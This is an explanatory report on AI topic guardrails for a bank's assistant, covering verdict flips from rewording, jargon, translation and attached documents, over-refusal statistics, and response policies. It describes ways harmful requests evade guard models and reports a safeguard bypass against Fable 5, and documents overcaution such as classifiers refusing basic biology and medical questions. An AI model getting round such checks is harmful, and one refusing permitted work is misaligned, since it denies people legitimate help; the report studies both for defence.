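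With that target, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian. These averages weight the three groups equally, regardless of how many answers each contains. Accuracy rose for five of the six models and barely changed for the sixth. The scores also became better estimates of how often the guard was right, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

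The gains carried over only partly to styles the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe answers rose for three, including the larger Granite Guardian, where they went from 18.9% to 26.9%. So the tiny rates in the table's last column apply to ordinary paraphrases, but not to every style a customer might use.

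A later study found much smaller effects. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email, is safe. They reworded 58 English instructions in six ways, including typos, synonyms, terse wording and a casual style. They also made a placebo version that changed only the spacing, because some guards give different verdicts on nearly identical text. Averaged over the six ways, rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. For ShieldAgent, a guard trained specifically to judge agents, the difference was 3.5 points.

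The two results are compatible. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard was judging, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request and left the action under judgment unchanged. Some guards hardly need the request to judge the action. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts on the original instructions when the researchers removed the request. A topic guardrail on a customer's message has only the customer's words to judge, so Pinneri and Louizos's study is closer to the bank's problem in that respect, even though it tested older guard models and concerns hate speech.

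Tests of rewording should include a placebo, such as changing only the spacing. That change alone flipped 12.7% of verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A bank that sees a verdict change after a rewording should therefore run the original message several times before attributing the change to the wording.

### Professional jargon

A guard that can't interpret a field's jargon can miss harmful requests that use it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading someone about what the assets are worth.

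The team, from KakaoBank and the South Korean university KAIST, built a test of 2,275 items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Some items are prompts alone and others include answers. The table gives F1 for seven systems. ExpGuard is the team's own guard model, and WildGuard is an earlier open one.

| System | F1 on prompts (%) | F1 on answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.5 | 0.6 |
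| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

OpenAI's score means its tool flagged hardly any of the harmful items. But OpenAI and Microsoft built these tools for subjects such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and neither has a category for bad professional advice or accounting tricks. On a test set that OpenAI made for its own categories, the two tools scored 79.0% and 80.6%. The comparison mainly shows that a bank shouldn't expect a general moderation tool to serve as a topic guardrail too.

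The way the team made the prompts also puts word-based tools at a disadvantage. It collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. For the short prompts, it told GPT-4o to avoid openly harmful keywords and use technical terms instead. Real customers may write quite differently.

ExpGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test data. Without the specialised data in training, its F1 on prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's. This suggests that examples from the bank's own field are worth collecting, but ExpGuard's lead would probably shrink on prompts from another source.

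Three language models labelled the items, and the team kept an item only if at least two chose the same category. Authors with banking experience then checked the financial items and agreed closely with the models. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest, and some labels are debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers so that every outcome pays) is labelled harmful, partly because many betting sites forbid methods used for it.

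Most of these items are harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure how well a guard separates advice from information. It wouldn't cover a lawful question such as "Is this a good time to add duration?" All the items are also in English.

### Other languages

A word list in one language usually finds nothing in another, so a check that relies on it can pass text it should flag. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, extended its software to English. One step still used a list of banned Russian words, which never matched the English text, so the software reported a pass with no findings. The paper reports twelve faults of this kind, in which a language-dependent step failed without an error. If a bank's Spanish-speaking customers never trigger its block list, the bank should first check whether the list includes Spanish words.

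Guard models do better than word lists, but unevenly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, using about 140 statements in each of 11 languages. The table gives the percentage that each of three systems missed.

| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard |
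|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 61 | 9 | 1 |
| Spanish | 63 | 9 | 4 |
| Polish | 85 | 19 | 3 |
| Arabic | 100 | 63 | 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 100 | 77 | 40 |

The keyword list has Hindi words in Hindi script, so it can't match Hindi in Latin letters. Qwen3Guard also missed most of these statements, although its makers report that it covers 119 languages. A buyer therefore can't learn much about accuracy in any one language from a supplier's list of supported languages.

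PolyGuard's figures are low partly because it tends to flag almost anything. It also flagged more than half of the harmless look-alikes in every language. Both guard models are meant to judge requests to an assistant, which is a different task from detecting hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software, so they have some interest in finding faults in keyword-based systems. But anyone can check the main result, because the test statements and the guard models are public.

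*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to professional topics. It starts from questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and bankers. Language models turned the questions into policies and conversations, and Google Translate translated both into ten African languages. The guard had to classify whether the assistant's answers broke the policy. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

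| Guard model | Everything in English | Policy in English, conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the smaller one in all three settings, and far worse when the policy was also in an African language. Eleven of the 15 models in the study did better with an English policy than with a translated one. A bank whose customers write in Swahili could reasonably start with its English policy and translate it only if tests show a benefit.

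Bad translation may explain part of the decline. The researchers discarded low-scoring translations, but native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. The error rate also varied by language. With policies written in English, it was 19% for Swahili and 41% for Ewe, which is spoken mainly in Ghana and Togo.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger avoided part of this problem by translating only the user's instruction and leaving the rest in English. Among guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French flipped verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the placebo did, and translation into Amharic, an Ethiopian language, did so 4.4 points more often. Verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed by about one point or less in the languages the researchers tried.

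The errors also differed in direction. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. All the significant losses of recall, the largest being 7.4 points, were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Averages like these can hide a complete failure on one request. TS-Guard, a specialised model, blocked 12% of an agent's steps when a user asked in English for a hotel in Paris and 92% when the request was in Turkish.

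*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, offers a plausible explanation. A guard may handle a language well but still misjudge borderline requests because its training included few examples of them in that language. It may also learn to treat a non-Latin script itself as a warning sign. The first problem can cause misses and the second can cause false alarms, so a single score for each language can't distinguish them.

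Harmful prompts aren't always riskier in rarer languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Both results concern the main model's responses, and a separate guardrail may behave differently.

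The language of the rule can matter even when the conversation stays the same. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, judges from different companies agreed less about Korean conversations when the rule was in Korean (an agreement score of 0.55) than when it was in English (0.71). Asking each judge to explain its reasoning first raised the scores to 0.64 and 0.78, but didn't close the gap.

### The same question with documents attached

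A guard can change its verdict even when the customer's wording stays the same. She and colleagues attached Wikipedia documents to harmful questions, and verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases. They also tested guards that check answers. They collected 54,179 answers from eight language models and showed each guard the answer twice, once with the plain question and once with the documents included. The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases. The researchers labelled 150 of these flips by hand, and 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

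One document caused most of the effect, and going from one to ten added relatively little for most guards. Random documents also caused flips, though usually fewer than relevant ones. A bank therefore can't solve the problem just by attaching fewer factsheets or choosing them more carefully.

The documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe". When the researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, guards changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases. Only a third of those changes were mistakes, and the rest corrected false alarms. The researchers suggest that guards may associate calm, informative text with safe content. A fund's factsheet has the same tone, so it might make a request for investment advice look like a request for information, although nobody seems to have tested this.

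Two simple remedies helped only slightly. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards that checked questions, a larger share of the remaining flips were mistakes.

The bank can avoid the problem when checking the customer's message by running the guardrail before the system attaches any documents. This is harder when checking the answer if the guard needs the factsheet to distinguish quotations from the assistant's own recommendations.

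## How often are harmless questions blocked?

The Scunthorpe problem is the standard example of a literal filter blocking innocent text. It got its name in April 1996, when the profanity filter at AOL, then a large internet provider, stopped people in Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Whole-word matching would have fixed AOL's filter, but it doesn't help when innocent text contains a listed word in full. In 2003, a filter at the House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill while Parliament was debating it. In 2006, a man in Manchester couldn't get his emails about a planning application through to the council because they used the word "erection" for a building.

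A classifier can make the same mistake without a keyword list. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The word "kill" is common in the harmful requests the classifier was trained to reject. Researchers call this over-refusal when the main model does it. The customer usually can't tell whether a guardrail or the main model blocked the question, and tests of the two show similar kinds of error, so this section covers both.

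Measured rates range from zero to over 90%, depending mostly on how closely the harmless test messages resemble the ones the system should block.

### When the topic is rare

Rahbar and colleagues gave precision and recall for their customer service calls, where about 24% of the pairs of remark and topic were matches. The false positive rate follows from those figures. If *p* is the share of matches,

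false positive rate = recall × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision

For keyword patterns, the result is 0.625 × 0.24/0.76 × 0.15/0.85, or about 3.5%. The last fraction is the number of false alarms for each correct match. For Gemini 3 Flash, the language model with the highest F1, the result is about 4%.

Those rates sound low. But suppose a bank applied the same methods to 10,000 messages, of which only 100 were sensitive.

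| Method | Sensitive messages stopped, out of 100 | Harmless messages stopped, out of 9,900 | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword patterns | 63 | 345 | 15% |
| Embeddings (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 73 | 1,032 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 313 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 163 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 401 | 17% |

About five in six of the messages Gemini 3 Flash blocks are harmless, only a slightly smaller share than with keyword patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash would block far fewer harmless messages than the other two Gemini models in the table, even though its F1 was lower. A bank whose restricted topic rarely comes up might well prefer it, but wouldn't learn this from F1 scores on a test where a quarter of the items are matches.

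The bank's real rates could be lower if its everyday messages are easier to classify than the callers' remarks. But a company with several sensitive topics runs a separate check for each. If ten checks each stopped 3.5% of harmless messages and their mistakes were independent, at least one check would stop 30% of harmless messages (1 − 0.965¹⁰). The real total would be lower because several checks can stop the same oddly worded message, but it would still be well above 3.5%.

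### Safety, usefulness and delay

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared commercial guardrails, small classifiers, guard models and general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators. One set of tests contained harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards. The other contained harmless prompts, including some that look harmful because they use the vocabulary of crime, medicine or law. They also timed each check.

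The table shows results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and on WildJailbreak, a set of attacks. The third column uses the paper's F1 scores to calculate the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail let through. If every prompt in a set is harmless, that share is *F* / (2 − *F*), where *F* is the F1 score.

| Guardrail | F1 on PHTest | Harmless prompts blocked (approx.) | F1 on WildJailbreak | Delay in seconds |
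|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 1.000 | 0% | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 12% | 0.785 | 0.20 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 15% | 0.843 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 6% | 0.636 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.975 | 5% | 0.819 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.962 | 7% | 0.909 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short prompt | 0.963 | 7% | 0.778 | 0.58 |
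| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 30% | 0.895 | 1.84 |

Azure blocked no harmless prompts, but that means little because it also flagged few of the attacks. When told to reason step by step, Gemini caught more attacks, but it also blocked about four times as many harmless prompts and took three times as long.

Making a guardrail safer means giving up some usefulness or speed only if the guardrail is already well designed, and many aren't. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in safety has this drawback, but their results support only the narrower claim. A detailed prompt made GPT-4o much better at catching attacks, but it also wrongly blocked about two more of every 100 harmless prompts and added 0.3 seconds of delay, which many companies would accept. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score on both sets of prompts and took over three times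 as long as a short prompt, so it had no benefit there.

Block rates also varied widely between sets of harmless prompts. On a second set of look-alikes, which the team made by removing the harmful items from a collection of suspected attacks, Azure blocked about 32% and Bedrock about 62%. Bedrock also blocked roughly 94% of a popular collection of prompts that ask a model to play a role, such as a travel guide. Its filter for manipulation attempts probably reacted to the instruction to "act as" something else. These blocks would matter more for a language-learning app, which depends on role-play, than for a bank, whose customers rarely write such prompts.

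All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrail does well in the comparison. The moderators' instructions covered crime, hate, self-harm and similar subjects but not professional advice, so a bank can't use the table to determine its own error rate.

### From XSTest to the newest tests

XSTest was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, worded to resemble unsafe ones (as described in *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). *OR-Bench* (2024) followed with 80,000 prompts, including a difficult subset of 1,000, and a further 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Its tests of 32 models suggested that safer models also refuse harmless prompts more often.

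A more recent audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

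*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found almost no correlation across 72 models given instructions for a health-care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't contradict the Gemini result above. Making one system stricter can still increase its wrong refusals. But frequent refusals aren't evidence that a model is safe.

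Speech models have the same problem. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless audio that sounded harmful. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate, which suggests that missing context caused some refusals.

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. They posed each task three times, for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Only a third of the prompts were harmless, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers also measured how well each model distinguished the three levels of risk. Grok 4.20 did this best, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished them much less well than earlier versions and didn't catch more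 of the risky prompts, so its added caution seems to have mostly blocked legitimate work.

### Medical, legal and financial questions

Wrong refusals of ordinary professional questions are uncommon. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests that break professional ethics. To check that models weren't passing by refusing everything, it also used 2,000 harmless questions each from law, finance and medicine. General-purpose models refused fewer than 1% in every field. Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.1% in law, 0.8% in finance and 1.0% in medicine.

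These questions came from existing knowledge tests, such as medical exams and calculations based on company reports. Customers' questions are more personal. For example, "My blood pressure is 150 over 95. Can I keep taking ibuprofen?" looks much more like a request for advice than an exam question about the same drug.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to that difficulty in *POLY-GUARD*. They generated unsafe examples from published rules for each field, then rewrote them as safe examples on the same subject. The paper reports F1 and recall for 19 guardrails. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the false positive rate is 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall, which gives these approximate figures.

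| Guardrail | Finance: unsafe caught | Finance: safe flagged | Law: unsafe caught | Law: safe flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 1 | 14% | under 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49% | 49% | 49% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53% | 12% | 33% | 11% |

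Llama Guard 3 flagged about 1% of Hui and colleagues' legal questions but roughly 73% of these safe legal examples. On this test, it flagged safe examples more often than unsafe ones, so reversing its verdicts would have given better results. A likely cause is the "Specialized Advice" category, which Llama Guard 1 lacked. A safe example that gives legal or financial guidance fits the category's wording even though it breaks none of the test's rules.

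WildGuard and Granite Guardian show that a guard model can do much better on the same material. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails in general miss unsafe content more often than they flag safe content. But language models wrote the examples, which concern fraud, forged evidence and similar misconduct, so a bank that wants to separate advice from information would still need its own test.

Refusal rates are low for mental health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) ran 610 conversations through 20 models, and only two of the models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), all about diseases such as Alzheimer's.

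The highest rates on medical questions came from a filter aimed at biological weapons. The filter, a separate classifier that Anthropic released with Fable 5 in June 2026, blocked almost everything to do with biology. Reporters at The Verge found that it blocked questions about what causes hay fever and how asthma drugs work, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on their test, *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026).

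Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured how often the model refused biomedical questions before Anthropic changed the classifier. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20.0% of questions about research abstracts. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms of a rare disease. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions in these text tests. With more neutral wording, Fable 5 answered only 104 of the diagnosis requests it had refused.

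Of the licensing questions that were refused, 92% were in the part of the exam that covers basic science, where a question about how a receptor works can look like laboratory research. Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals, since Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, at least as high as the other models' scores. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026, so these rates no longer apply, but they show how often a check can block questions it wasn't meant to block.

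### Who gets blocked

Keyword blocklists most often wrongly block people whose ordinary vocabulary includes listed words. When Google made C4, a collection of web pages for training language models, it dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene words. In 2021, Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% in white American English. It also removed a higher share of pages that mention gay and lesbian people. Much of the excluded text wasn't sexual, and some of it concerned medicine or law. The list filtered training data rather than users' questions, but an assistant that used it would refuse the same kinds of text.

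Models trained on examples show similar patterns. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mention Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mention Latino people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory. The models were less reliable at refusing attacks on disabled people, so frequent refusals of prompts about one group don't mean that every group is well protected.

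Language makes a smaller difference in the available figures. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

People who ask about sexual health, pregnancy or abuse are at particular risk of being blocked because they often can't describe the problem without words that a filter for sex or violence would list. Here are two invented examples.

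- "Is it normal to bleed after sex at ten weeks pregnant?"
- "My husband forced me last night. Is that a crime if we're married?"

A keyword trigger for sexual content would stop the first message. The second has no obvious keyword, but a classifier for sexual violence could flag it as readily as a request to commit the crime. The tests above don't give separate error rates for such questions, so the evidence that these users fare worse comes mainly from how filters work and from the C4 study. A company that expects these questions should write its own harmless examples and count the failures separately, since an average over all traffic would hide them.

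Counting only flat refusals also understates the problem. HealMed counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studies how people seeking mental health support experience refusals, defines refusal more broadly, to include replies that change the subject. By that definition, answering the question about bleeding with general advice on healthy pregnancy would count as a refusal.

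### When a false block is worth it

Blocking some harmless questions is reasonable if it helps avoid letting through a very dangerous one, as Anthropic argues about biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company explains that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists may have to grow a pathogen to make a vaccine against it. Anthropic expected many false blocks at launch and accepted them because a single miss could be catastrophic. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

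Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach in computer security. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". With this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

The argument is strongest if the blocked answer would give an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere. The same document describes a case that didn't meet this condition. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so blocking the method probably had little direct safety benefit. The company blocked it anyway, even though this meant blocking harmless coding requests more often. But Anthropic had other reasons to act. After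 learning of the finding, the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time.

A wide margin also needs a better justification once a more accurate check is possible. Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in its tests. If the new classifier still catches what it should, at most about 15% of the old blocks were on requests that the company wants to stop. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but doesn't report a miss rate. According to Anthropic's support pages, the later Fable 5.2 still checks every request, and the company is trying to reduce false positives.

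The case for blocking harmless questions as a precaution is weaker for investment advice than for biological weapons. A bad recommendation could cost a customer a lot of money and get the bank into trouble with its regulator, but letting one through in thousands of conversations is seldom catastrophic, and the customer can quickly find similar advice online. A bank should therefore accept fewer wrongly blocked questions for each bad recommendation it prevents, because the blocking threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

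How much a wrong block matters also depends on what the user gets instead. When the classifier blocked a question in Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5's users got an answer from an older model, which was nearly always good enough for questions about hay fever. Okonkwo and colleagues used the programming interface, which had the same classifier, and found no sign of a switch to another model in any of 1,945 refusals, so researchers there got no answer.

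## What happens after a sensitive topic is detected?

After a guardrail detects a sensitive topic, the system's response can range from logging the match to alerting the police. Stronger responses usually do more damage when the match is wrong, so a match that justifies a short notice may not justify ending the chat. The table lists eight common responses, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Example at the bank | Evidence that would justify it |
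|---|---|---|
| Log only | The assistant answers as usual and the match goes into a report | Any match, even from a rule on trial |
| Add a notice | "This is general information, not personal advice." | The topic is probably present |
| Ask a clarifying question | "Do you want to know how gold funds work, or whether to buy one?" | The topic is clear but the intent isn't |
| Answer in general terms | The assistant explains why gold prices move but recommends nothing | The customer probably wants advice |
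| Show a fixed message | "I can't recommend investments, but an adviser can help." | The customer clearly wants advice |
| Switch model | A slower model with stricter instructions writes the reply | The usual model handles such messages badly |
| Hand over to a person | A member of the fraud team joins the chat | The customer needs something only staff can do |
| Alert a third party | The bank calls the police | There are specific signs of serious, imminent harm |

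The order is only approximate. A switch to a better model may not bother the customer, whereas a fixed message can end the conversation without helping. Even logging has a drawback, because the log records customers' debts and illnesses and the bank has to control who reads it. A clarifying question requires one extra message from the customer, which is fine for "Is gold any good?" but not for someone who has a scammer on the phone.

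### How likely the match has to be

A response is worth using if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the match is correct, *b* the benefit of responding to a correct match, and *c* the cost of responding to a wrong one. The condition is

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Here are some invented values for the bank.

| Response | Benefit if the match is correct | Cost if it is wrong | Minimum probability |
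|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a notice | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Show a fixed message | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| End the chat | 30 | 60 | 67% |

In the example at the start, 31% of the messages that the bank's guardrail stopped were requests for investment advice. At that precision, the notice does more good than harm, the fixed message does slightly more harm than good, and ending the chat would do much more harm than good. The bank could reserve the fixed message for matches with higher scores, which are more likely to be correct. The formula compares each response with doing nothing, so if a general answer would prevent nearly as much harm as a fixed message, the bank should compare those two directly.

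A serious enough danger can justify acting on a small probability. If a customer might be suicidal, showing the number of a crisis line could save a life and does almost no harm, so even a 2% chance may be enough. Calling the police needs much stronger evidence. It could also save a life, but a mistaken call can frighten or endanger the customer, and it may deter other people from telling the assistant anything.

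### A decision table for the bank

The bank can list its responses in a table by topic, customer intent, classifier confidence and urgency. In this example, a confidence score below 0.5 is low, 0.5 to 0.8 is medium and above 0.8 is high. A real bank would have to choose those limits by testing the classifier on its own messages.

| Topic | Intent | Confidence | Urgency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
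| Investments | Wants a fact or definition | Any | Low | Answer normally |
| Investments | May want a recommendation | Low | Low | Ask a clarifying question |
| Investments | Wants a recommendation | Medium | Low | Answer in general terms, with a notice |
| Investments | Wants a recommendation | High | Low | Show the fixed message and offer an appointment |
| Investments | Wants a recommendation | High | Deadline today | Bring an adviser into the chat |
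| Fraud | Reports a scam or pressure to move money | Medium or high | High | Hand over to the fraud team at once |
| Self-harm | Seems distressed, mentions no plan | Low or medium | Unclear | Switch to a stricter model and give a crisis line |
| Self-harm | Describes a plan | Medium or high | High | Give a crisis line and hand over to trained staff |

"Should I invest in gold?" would probably get the fixed message. The savings question is less direct, so it might score 0.7 and get a general answer about inflation and the main places people keep money. The question about the word "bond" gets an ordinary definition. The question about the gold card's fee doesn't match any row.

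Urgency needs its own check, because a classifier can identify with high confidence that a message is about gold without detecting whether the customer has to decide today. Suppose a customer writes, "Someone from your security team just rang and told me to move my savings. Where should I put them?" Both the investment row and the fraud row apply. The bank should follow the fraud row because it is more urgent, and offering an appointment next Tuesday would leave the customer talking to the scammer.

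The last row also needs a plan for times when no trained person is on duty, such as three in the morning. The assistant should tell the customer that no one is available and give the crisis line, rather than leave them waiting for someone to join.

### One message or the whole conversation

One way to catch a danger that becomes clear only over several messages is a running score, which adds each new message's score to a reduced version of the previous total:

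running score = 0.7 × previous running score + score of the new message

Suppose the bank's threshold for self-harm is 0.8 and a customer sends these three messages. The scores are invented.

| Message | Score | Running score |
|---|---:|---:|
| "I've lost everything and my wife doesn't know." | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "What happens to the mortgage if I die?" | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| "Does my life insurance pay out whatever the cause?" | 0.50 | 0.98 |

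No single message reaches the threshold, but the running score passes it at the third. The factor of 0.7 makes old messages count for less, so a remark early in a long chat doesn't affect the score forever. A message that scores 0.9 would still trigger the response immediately.

Long conversations also give a guardrail more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 5% of harmless 50-message chats (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A mistake matters little if the guardrail's response applies only to the flagged message. But if a flag puts the rest of the chat in a stricter mode, about 5% of these harmless chats would end up in that mode.

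ChatGPT can also take into account warning signs from earlier chats. According to NeuronFeed, a specialised model records these signs in short notes called "safety summaries", which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The quality of ordinary chats stayed about the same.

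The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Some summaries therefore probably contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT needlessly guarded in a later, unrelated chat.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced restrictions on information about violence that use several kinds of trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking. For other information that people could misuse, it will be more cautious if recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even without such signs. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone is fixated on violence.

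### OpenAI's switch to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some messages from distressed ChatGPT users to a different model. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) said the router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

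The announcement came a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported. Earlier that year, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

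Users noticed the switching before OpenAI explained it in any detail. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data from ChatGPT showed that some prompts were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reports that in Lex's tests this model often received harmless prompts that were merely emotional or personal, as well as questions about the assistant's persona or awareness. Another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to receive prompts that might be asking for something illegal. Other users got similar results. These informal tests by people outside the company suggest that the router rerouted a broad range of prompts, but they don't provide a false positive rate.

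Many of the complaints were about secrecy and the loss of choice. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers". In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user who had picked the older GPT-4o reported answers labelled "GPT-5 used" and complained that the change altered the tone and depth of emotional and creative conversations.

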